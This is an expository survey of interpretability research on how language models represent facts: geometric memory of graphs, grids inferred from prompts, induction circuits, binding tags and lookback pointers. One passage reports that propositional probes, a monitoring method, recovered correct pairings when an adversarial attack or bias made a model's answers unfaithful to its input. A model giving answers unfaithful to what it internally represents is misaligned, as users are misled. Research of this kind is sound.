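The strongest evidence for a shared layout comes from networks trained only on links between points. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of storing a graph. Let Φ(u) be the vector for point u. A lookup store gives the points arbitrary vectors and keeps the links in a separate weight matrix W, so the score for going from u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). A geometric store arranges the vectors so that Φ(u)·Φ(v) is high for points that are close in the graph, including points that never appeared together in training.

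One experiment tested which kind transformers learn, using a graph with many separate paths leading out from one centre. The models were trained on every link, one pair of points at a time. For 75% of the paths, they were also trained to name the first point after the centre when given the point at the far end. They could then do this for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 points.

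A lookup store would have to work back along the path one link at a time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn this without help on the intermediate steps should grow exponentially with the length of the path, which was up to ten links. When they froze the points' vectors so that no layout could form, models failed at the task.

A line of seven points shows how a layout makes the question easy to answer. The centre point is R, and a path of three points leads out from it on each side. The slowest wave along the line, the same kind of pattern that arranged the seasons, gives each point one coordinate.

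| A3 | A2 | A1 | R | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

To get from R to A3, the model must choose between A1 and B1. Neither has a link to A3, but A3 × A1 is 0.42 and A3 × B1 is −0.42, so a single multiplication gives the answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found slow patterns like this in a very simple two-layer network, and a rougher version of the same layout in transformers. In the large graphs, the vectors for the two ends of each path were more similar than vectors from different paths, even when the models had been trained only on the links and not on finding paths.

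The models didn't need a layout to memorise the links. On tiny graphs, a lookup store would have fitted the links equally well, and it formed after two training steps, while a layout took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why the layout forms anyway. They suspect that transformers mix both kinds of storage, and say it is unclear how to separate them in a deep network. Their graphs were artificial, and they don't claim that the result extends to facts in ordinary text.

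### Isolated facts and connected facts

These results seem to conflict with the reversal curse. The product Φ(u)·Φ(v) is the same in either order, so a model that stored facts only in this geometric form would answer a reversed question as easily as the original. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train their transformers on links in both directions for them to find paths in large graphs, which suggests that the transformers didn't store links only in this form.

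The kinds of facts were also different. Berglund and colleagues' celebrities formed isolated pairs, with no link from Daphne Barrington to anyone else in the data, so there was no larger structure for a layout to capture. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that a lookup store adequately describes such disconnected facts, and that the geometric view seems necessary only when facts depend on each other. The reversal curse is therefore good evidence about isolated facts but much weaker evidence about places, because each place has many neighbours.

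Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, applied both tests to connected facts. They placed 2,048 entities in three different circular orders and trained a small transformer on relations such as "two steps clockwise". The model's activations formed rings that matched the orders. The training data directly stated some relations in only one direction, and the model supplied the other direction with 94% to 99% accuracy. It also combined pairs of relations correctly in 79% to 94% of unseen cases. The model could therefore supply relations that were not directly stated, but a model that had learned general rules for reversing and combining relations might do as well without using the rings.

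Rank-one editing did not move an entity neatly to a new place on the ring. Accuracy on facts that the method was supposed to protect fell by about 2 points when the new neighbour was one step away from the old one, and by about 67 points when it was two steps away, where the ring also became badly distorted. Similarly, after edits to Llama 3 8B such as changing "eight months after January" from September to August, the month circle lost more of its shape the further the new answers were from the true ones.

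This damage did not spread in the orderly way Camp describes for maps, but the edits were also unlike moving a marker on a map, because they changed one relation and left in place the statements that contradicted it. No ring can satisfy both the new relation and those statements. A fairer test would move one entity by changing its relations together, then check whether any relations left out of the edit change to match. Until someone does this with facts from ordinary text, the evidence suggests that isolated facts are stored separately, and that facts share some layout where many of them constrain one another.

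## Grids that a model infers from a single prompt

The shared layouts in the last section formed during training. A language model can also infer a new arrangement from a single prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers can then choose an arrangement unrelated to the training text, and they know all the information the model has been given about it.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk on this grid, written as a list of words with no mention of the grid. Each word in the list was horizontally or vertically next to the one before it. The model had to continue the walk, and any neighbour of the latest word was a correct answer.

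They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over the most recent part of the prompt, then plotted the averages along the two dimensions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew, the 16 points moved into a recognisable, slightly uneven grid. A ring of words gave a similar result. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions in the ring.

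A new layout can coexist with an old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the weekdays in a scrambled ring, the two main dimensions of the model's representations still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth dimensions, and the model followed the new links well when the prompt was long enough.

### Two ways to measure the grid

Park and colleagues tracked the change with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between neighbours. If h_i is the average activation for word i, then

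E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together, but it also falls if all the activations shrink, and it is zero if they are all identical. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore divided it by the same sum over all pairs of words. They also calculated a distance correlation, which compares the distances between activations with the number of steps between the words on the grid.

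Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" lie in a line in that order, and each activation is a single number. The table counts each pair once.

| | apple | sand | math | Energy, neighbours | Energy, all pairs | Ratio | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the prompt | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3² + 2² = 13 | 13 + 1² = 14 | 0.93 | −0.87 |
| Later in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 + 2² = 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

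Early on, "apple" and "math" are the closest pair, although they are the furthest apart in the line. Later, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, exactly matching the number of steps between the words.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at continuing the walk. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it. They also proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing together, their main dimensions are the waves that vary most slowly across the graph, the same kind of pattern that arranged the four seasons in a circle. A process that only pulls neighbours' activations together might therefore be enough to produce the grid.

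### Continuing the walk by copying

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model predicts the next word using induction circuits, which consist of two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to the activation for the current word. When "apple" comes up again, induction heads look for words that followed "apple" earlier and predict one of them, such as "bird". In a random walk, every word that followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so the circuit gives valid answers without a grid.

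Arditi tested this by disabling attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the total probability the model gave to valid next words.

| Heads disabled | Probability of a valid next word |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Disabling the previous-token heads also broke up the grid, while disabling the induction heads left it intact. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product, because each word's activation includes part of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. To show that this could be enough, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which produced a clear grid in one step. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the real grid takes so long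 to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

Other experiments suggest that the grid affects the model's predictions. Park and colleagues moved the latest word's activation to a different word's position in the two main dimensions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three dimensions raised this to 68%. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing three dimensions that contained the grid lowered the probability of valid next words from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

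The dimensions that contain the grid therefore matter, but the distances within them may not. These dimensions also help distinguish one word from another, so changing them could make an induction head look up the wrong word. Like the relocation edit in the Manhattan model, these experiments don't show that the model depends on relations between items.

### Transitions that the prompt never contained

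A circuit that only copies exact pairs of words can't predict a pair that hasn't appeared before. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-27B on a hidden four-by-four grid. Each point had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. The prompt followed a walk between neighbouring points, with only one randomly chosen word for each point visited.

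Hosseini and colleagues left some transitions between words at neighbouring grid points out of the prompt. When the test sequence reached one of these transitions, the model still favoured words from neighbouring points over words from elsewhere, though by about 0.78 standard deviations less than for transitions it had seen.

This result shows that the model doesn't only copy exact pairs, but it could still be copying more loosely. Suppose that "rice" has followed "dog" in the prompt but has not followed "horse". A model that learned in training that "dog" and "horse" have similar meanings could predict "rice" after "horse" too. It would need to know only that foods follow animals, not where either group lies on the grid. Putting four unrelated words at each point would remove this shortcut.

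Hosseini and colleagues also used a six-by-six grid with one word per point. Including a five-word test sequence earlier in the prompt made almost no difference to the model's predictions, which they take as evidence that the model doesn't rely only on copying. However, they had excluded only runs of four or more words of the test sequence from the other prompts. Word pairs could still occur, and a prompt of about a thousand words would contain nearly all of them, so a circuit that copies pairs would have done well with or without the full sequence.

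In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared grid and ring walks that ended on the same word. When they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's final activation in the ring prompt with the one from the grid prompt, the model favoured the word's grid neighbours, including some that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt. But those pairs could occur in the grid prompt, so an induction circuit might already have copied the answers into the activation. The effect on these unseen neighbours also appeared only in late layers, where an activation is likely to contain a nearly finished prediction.

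In prompts that mixed the two walks, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found the two layouts in separate dimensions, which they think copying alone would not produce. Their evidence for this is mainly visual. In the ring experiment, their normalised energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a clearer ring should have lowered it. They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure, which is plausible, but the evidence for copying is stronger.

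### When the task changes

A map should be useful for more than one task. Someone who has learned a town's street plan by walking around can also say which shop is two blocks south of the station. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it to respond. They call it flexibly deployable if the model can also use it for tasks other than the one that produced it.

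The experiments tested four open models, Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B, on grids of 16 and 25 words and on lines of the same lengths. In one condition, the walk formed the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The models reliably chose valid words in the first condition but struggled in the second, even with longer prompts.

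The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both conditions, so a worse layout can't explain the difference, but copying might. In the first condition, the model predicts the next word directly from the latest word in the walk, which is what an induction head needs. In the second, several formatting tokens come between the walk and the answer, so the model first has to retrieve the latest word.

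Lepori and colleagues then introduced a task they call adaptive world modelling. The prompt gave the walk and then pairs of words related by a spatial rule, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly overall. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the rules "one step down" and "two steps down" on the four-by-four grid.

Even 40% is close to what a model could achieve by guessing. For "one step down", the answer is always a neighbour of the starting word, and the walk shows which words are neighbours. Lepori and colleagues calculate that choosing a neighbour at random would be correct 33.3% of the time on the four-by-four grid and 31.2% on the five-by-five grid.

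They give no baseline for "two steps down", but we can calculate one from the four-by-four grid. The starting words are all in the top two rows and the answers are all in the bottom two, so six different examples use 12 of the 16 words. The question uses one of the remaining four. A model that guessed at random among the other three would be right a third of the time without knowing anything about the grid. The result for two steps therefore provides little more evidence of a usable map than the result for one step.

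### The same grid in written coordinates

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they couldn't learn the rule from the examples. They replaced the walk with a written list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some of the open models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid for both rules. These models could therefore work out and apply the rule when the prompt included each word's position.

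This comparison between an inferred layout and a stated description is unusually direct, because the two cases use the same model, grid and rule and differ only in how the model learns the positions. The models made much better use of separate written entries than of a layout that researchers could read from their activations. In the Manhattan model, by contrast, training had rewarded reaching destinations, and the model used its position code to plan turns.

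However, the coordinates give the model information that the walk doesn't. A walk shows which words are neighbours, but not which direction is down. Rotating or reflecting a square grid leaves every connection unchanged, so the model has to work out the direction from the examples. Coordinates specify the direction, so "two steps down" only means adding 2 to a number. A fairer comparison would use written statements such as "apple is next to sand", which give the same connections as the walk. If models still did much better with the written statements, the problem would be the layout they infer from the walk. If they did equally badly with both, the problem would be getting from connections to positions.

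The comparison also doesn't show how the model represents the coordinates internally. It might search the list for the right entry, or it might build a layout from the list that is easier to use than the one it builds from a walk. Ransome's results suggest that the layout inferred from a walk may still help the model continue the walk, so the comparison doesn't show that this layout has no function.

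One possible reason the layout doesn't transfer is that it forms too late. Early layers keep more of the words' ordinary meanings, and the grid becomes clear only in deeper layers, which may leave too few layers to work out a rule. Lepori and colleagues suggest making the layout available to earlier layers. They also found that the grid was less clear in the activations for the same words when they appeared in the examples.

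The two tasks may also depend on different attention heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads, which carry information about a task from its examples. In all three models they compared, disabling induction heads did more to reduce how much a longer text improved prediction, while disabling function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more. They didn't test spatial rules, but if the same division applies here, a model could continue a walk well without making its grid available to the heads that apply a rule.

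Lepori and colleagues also tested four closed models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With written coordinates, the two Gemini models got nearly everything right. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their results on walks, but they still made mistakes.

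Lepori and colleagues could not examine these models' activations, so the models' partial success may come from statements in their written reasoning rather than from an internal layout. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens lowered its scores, but turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning sometimes improved Flash's scores. All four models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

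## How a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity

In the grid prompts, the model had to work out where each word belonged. Most text involves a more basic problem, which psychologists call the binding problem. After reading about a green square and a blue circle, a reader has to remember which shape is which color.

Suppose a network represented the scene by adding up the vectors for its features:

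v = green + square + blue + circle.

A blue square and a green circle have the same four features as a green square and a blue circle, so adding up the feature vectors gives the same result for both pairs. The sum shows which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour goes with which shape.

A transformer keeps a separate activation at each token, which helps it match attributes to entities, but words that belong together can be far apart in the text. In "the square and the circle are green and blue respectively", the shape word closest to "green" is "circle", although the square is the green one. Information also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "square" can't contain the colour that comes after it.

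A map links two markers by placing them at the same location. A sentence-like format has no such locations, so something else has to link "green" to "square" without changing either, as word order and grammar do in written English.

### Tags and variables

A cloakroom solves a binding problem by giving a coat and a person the same number. The number is a tag that links the two without recording whether the person owns the coat, made it or is collecting it for a friend.

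*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how a conventional computer handles variables. A variable is an address for the place in memory that contains its value, so one procedure can work with any value stored there. The value can even be another variable, which the computer looks up in the same way. For a model's internal code to count as a variable in this sense, the model should be able to use the code to find whatever value it points to. For a sentence-like format, the code should also show the item's role, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" pair the same two people in different roles.

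### Matching vectors

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B texts saying that Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. When they replaced the activation at "France" with one for a country from another text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. The country is therefore a separate part of the model's representation that researchers can replace.

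They proposed that the model adds a matching pair of vectors to each name and its country. If k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, the activations are

name: f(name) + e_k

country: g(country) + a_k

To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose vector matches hers. Researchers can't observe e_k or a_k directly, but they can estimate differences such as a₁ − a₀. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of first countries and of second countries over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries themselves average out, which leaves a₁ − a₀. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap a₀ and a₁, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

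The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries and between the names | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because the second exchange undid the first. If the edits had merely damaged the activations, two should have been worse than one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

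The tags are not tied to particular subject matter. In texts about three people and their capitals, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences estimated from other tasks. The task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, and random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 87% with tags from texts that listed all the names before all the countries, 80% with tags from texts about favourite foods, 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from short biographies.

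The tags also lie in a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs new tags by mixing known ones in different proportions, this time in LLaMA-13B. Most mixtures worked, including some well outside the range of the originals. But when the two tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, about what guessing between the two people would give. The tags therefore differ from the numbers on cloakroom tickets, which are as easy to tell apart when they are close as when they are far apart.

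Models don't use tags for every task. In a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B had to keep track of whether "A" or "C" stood for "Negative". Feng and Steinhardt replaced its activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it with those from a prompt where the labels were swapped. This switched the labels almost completely, even though the text at those tokens was the same in both prompts. The model had stored the label and the option together at those tokens. A combined entry has less sentence-like structure than a pair of tagged items.

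### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what determines an item's tag. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations for the boxes lay along one direction, in the order the text mentioned the boxes.

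They then took the activation for the first box in the question and moved it along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the objects after the coffee were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. With one to six steps, the model's output named these objects in order as the contents of Box Z, except that the third step produced the map again instead of the coat. Dai and colleagues suggest that such errors occur because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or pass over it.

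This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the answers hardly changed when they altered the positions that the model assigned to its activations, so that the first name appeared to stand where the second one had. Each activation already contained its tag, which moved with it. Dai and colleagues also put filler words in front of the list, which shifted every token without changing the order of the boxes. The position of a box's activation along the direction barely correlated with the length of the filler. The tag therefore records whether an item came first, second or third, rather than how many tokens preceded it.

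The order code has one of the properties of a map. Its layout matches an order, and moving a certain distance along it tends to move the answer by a matching number of places. Few of the earlier experiments varied a distance and found an effect that depended on it. However, the coffee comes before the stone only in the text, not in any order among the boxes themselves. The model uses a map-like code for the text to keep a list of facts about the world.

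Dai and colleagues also wrote texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in a box. The order codes of the first object and the first box still matched almost as closely as before. The model must therefore use something other than matching codes to represent that the coffee is in the box.

### Following a pointer back

A matching tag is useful only if the model can find the item that carries it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this search in Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

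In a process called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information that the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model produces its answer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information to the later token.

The model answers the question in two lookbacks. It first uses the order codes for Carla and the cup to find the order code for her drink, which is "second". It then uses that code to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found where each step takes place by swapping activations between stories one layer at a time.

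| Layers | Information that affects the answer |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Order codes at the names of the people and containers |
| 33–38 | Copies of those codes at the drink, with the drink's own order code |
| 34–52 | The order code of the correct drink, at the final token |
| From 56 | The drink itself, at the final token |

The evidence for a pointer comes from a second story, in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. Its correct answer is "tea", and the order code for that answer is "first". Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activation from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The only good explanation is that the activation copied at those earlier layers contained "first" but not yet a drink, and that the model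 then looked up the first drink in the original story.

This is similar to how a computer uses an address. But the experiment used only 80 stories for each comparison, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each story had only two people, so the experiment can't distinguish a code for "first" from a code for "the other one", and the tags never have to be close together.

### Four people and four foods

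Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that order of mention is only one of three ways models retrieve an item. To separate the three, they needed pairs of texts in which each method would lead to a different answer.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
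| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the final token's activation from the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. There are four possible results:

- "Jam" means that the activation contained a position. Ann is second in the second text, and the second food in the first text is jam.
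- "Ale" means that it contained the paired word. The model searched the first text for Ann and found her with ale.
- "Pie" means that it contained a direct pointer to the answer. The model searched for pie and found it with Pete.
- "Tea" means that the copied activation had no effect.

The direct pointer makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" than for finding "pie". It seems redundant for "pie", since a model that can already point to the word hardly needs to look for it. But "tea" comes after "Tim", so the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", and a search for "tea" won't lead there. The activation at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model follows.

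"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the researchers might have copied the answer itself rather than a pointer. To check, they changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which does not appear in the first text. If the copied activation had contained the answer, the model would have output "cod", but it did not. It did when they copied the activation from one layer later. The earlier activation must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

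In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, and many of the other answers came from groups near the right one. The model's codes for neighbouring groups overlap in the middle of the list. A classifier trained on the activations easily identified the first and last groups but often confused the middle ones, and it did worse on longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses nearby tags, which suggests that a pointer to the ninth group will also partly match the eighth and the tenth.

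The other two methods compensate. Models rely mainly on the direct pointer when the answer comes first in its group, mainly on the paired word when it comes last, and on both when it comes in the middle of a group of three. According to *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, slides by the same researchers, accuracy stays above 98% as the list grows.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in one formula. If the position code points to group p, the paired word to group l and the direct pointer to group r, the score for the answer in group i is

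Y_i = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p, so it can be wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two methods each add a single spike. The weights for the spikes also depend on where they fall. The researchers fitted the formula to the results of interventions covering 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, then scored how closely its predictions matched Gemma-2-2B's probabilities on new combinations, with 1 being a perfect match.

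| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the paired word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

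Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula reaches 95% agreement, compared with 44% for position alone, which was the prevailing explanation. The 44% is for a version in which position always picks out exactly one group. If position can be imprecise, it scores between 0.69 and 0.84 on its own, so much of the improvement comes from describing position better and only part from the two additional methods.

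The 95% figure comes from one model and one task, about musicians, their styles and their instruments. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a second task gave similar results. The wider claim about nine models and ten tasks is that position dominates at the ends of a list and the other methods matter more in the middle. All nine models showed this pattern on two tasks, but the researchers ran all ten tasks on only two models.

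The researchers also added filler sentences between the groups. As the text grew to about 10,000 tokens, the paired word had less influence, and the position code became nearly useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Variables in small programs

The lists above require a model to find one partner for one item. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to follow chains of variable assignments. The network had not previously been trained on language or code. Each program had 16 assignments, such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", followed by a question about one variable. To find the value of w, the network has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, ignoring chains that lead elsewhere.

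The model learned in three phases. At first, it learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This was often correct because long chains tended to start there. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original. The number moved from one assignment to the next in successive layers, and the network used one of the main attention heads from the second step again in the third. At the right-hand side of each assignment, the network stored the number and the variable's name in different dimensions. Swapping only the number dimensions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping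 only the name dimensions did so in 87%.

The network also generalises. A version that never saw 10% of the pairings of variables and numbers in training learned just as well. The original network had trained on chains of up to four steps, but remained accurate on chains of up to 13 when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. The result for the longest chains may be weaker evidence, because if those programs also had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, and so at most three wrong numbers to choose from. Longer programs with several chains of equal length would be a better test.

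The trained network never lost the first-line shortcut, which relies on where answers tend to be. When the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly moved the number there directly to the end. It followed chains when the shortcut would not work. It did badly on programs much shorter or longer than those in training.

### No complete list of facts

Wu and colleagues tested whether a network that handles variables keeps a table of their current values by fitting linear probes at the end of each line of a program. Probes at the best layer recovered the correct value for only 31% of the assigned variables, and the correct values for the whole program in 9% of cases. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a similar result for Llama-3.1-70B, given texts about objects in seven boxes. Probes on the final token found no consistent record of what all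 the boxes contained.

Othello-GPT, by contrast, has nearly the whole board available at every move. This is probably because any square can affect which moves are legal, whereas a question about one variable or box requires only one chain or one pair. A language model answering such questions can leave each fact at the tokens where the text stated it and look it up when a question requires it. The stored facts resemble a page of notes more than a map, though no single activation contains all of them.

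Researchers who want to read out such facts therefore have to find the pieces and put them together. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early method. The texts stated the amount and colour of the liquid in each of several beakers, then described changes. To test a statement about one beaker, the method used the language model to turn the statement into a vector, then compared that vector with the activations at the words that had introduced the beaker. A classifier chose the final state that fitted best.

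Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed "propositional probes" in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the method finds a part of the activation space in which tokens are similar if they belong together, such as a person and their occupation, and dissimilar otherwise. The pairings remained accurate even when bias or an adversarial attack made the model's answers unfaithful to the text. This suggests that the model can keep the right pairing internally and still give the wrong answer.

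A probe that outputs a complete statement doesn't show that the model stores one. The similarity between a name and "nurse" indicates that they go together, and the researchers can fill in "works as a" because they know what kind of word "nurse" is. These probes are evidence for the separate parts that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require, but the relation between those parts may come from the probe, as the eight-by-eight grid did in the Othello work.

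### Variables or approximate tags

The best evidence that models use genuine variables is that they look things up indirectly. Llama-3-70B retrieves a drink's position in the story, "first", and then uses it to retrieve the drink, "beer". The same "first" retrieves whichever drink comes first in the story. When a variable's value is another variable, Wu and colleagues' network looks up that second variable too. Tags that Feng and Steinhardt estimated from texts about foods or coloured shapes also work in texts about people and capitals. A model that stored each pair as a single unit, such as Alice-in-Paris or Bob-in-Bangkok, would not behave like this.

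A sceptic could reply that these codes only approximate variables. A computer is no more likely to confuse address 11 with 12 than with 90, but in language models nearby tags interfere with each other. A step along the order direction also sometimes leads to the wrong object, and items in the middle of a long list are harder to tell apart.

Graded tags could still work as discrete ones, provided that later processing reliably picks one item. Voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but the circuits treat every voltage in a certain range as a 1. Later processing does reliably pick one item in short lists, but in long ones the position code isn't reliable enough by itself, and the model depends partly on searching for the paired word. That search is more like looking through a page for the name "Ann" than following an address. It worked in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists because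 no name or food appeared twice. If a text said that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam and Ann hates pie, a search for "Ann" would find two entries, and the model would have to use the verb to choose between them.

The lack of a clear code for roles is a bigger problem for the sentence-like reading. Most of these experiments pair items of different kinds, such as people with countries or objects with boxes. A model that links Alice with France doesn't need to store which one lives in the other. With "John loves Mary", the same tag on both names wouldn't show who loves whom. Feng and Steinhardt's formula gives the name and the country different vectors, e_k and a_k, which could mark two roles, but they never put the same item in both roles.

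Prakash and colleagues' stories do contain one relation between items of the same kind. Some stories state that Bob can see what Carla does but Carla can't see what Bob does, and the model has to use this to answer questions about what each character believes. The researchers found that a code for visibility forms at that sentence and that later tokens attend to it. Their results are consistent with the code pointing to the character who is seen, but they say that stories with only two characters can't establish what it contains. Stories in which the same character sees one person and is seen by another would show whether the model distinguishes the two roles.

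## Family trees and rankings stated in a prompt

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) uses texts about families to study how models work out relationships that the text leaves unstated. In the main example, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. A model could place each woman in an internal family tree as it reads, so that Carol's position already marks her as Alice's granddaughter. Or it could store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

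The experiments used 11 open models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, in one of 14 settings that covered four kinds of relation.

| Kind of relation | Example prompt | Unstated relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | Carol is Alice's granddaughter |
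| Order (age, height, speed, rank, place) | The library is east of the museum. The museum is east of the station. | The station is west of the library |
| Signed interaction (genes, neurons) | Gene axs represses bpy. Gene bpy activates chh. | Gene axs represses chh |
| Equivalence | x is equal to y. y is not equal to z. | x is not equal to z |

The models had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning. In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters reliably inferred the unstated relationship. They did so even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers didn't depend on training data about particular people or places.

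### Splicing two prompts together

The method extends the swaps that Feng and Steinhardt used to study how models bind people to countries. Qin and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and recorded its activations in every layer at the words that state the relationships. They combined parts of the two recordings and held the combined activations fixed while the model processed a question. The model could get information about the family only from them, so its answers showed which relationships they supported.

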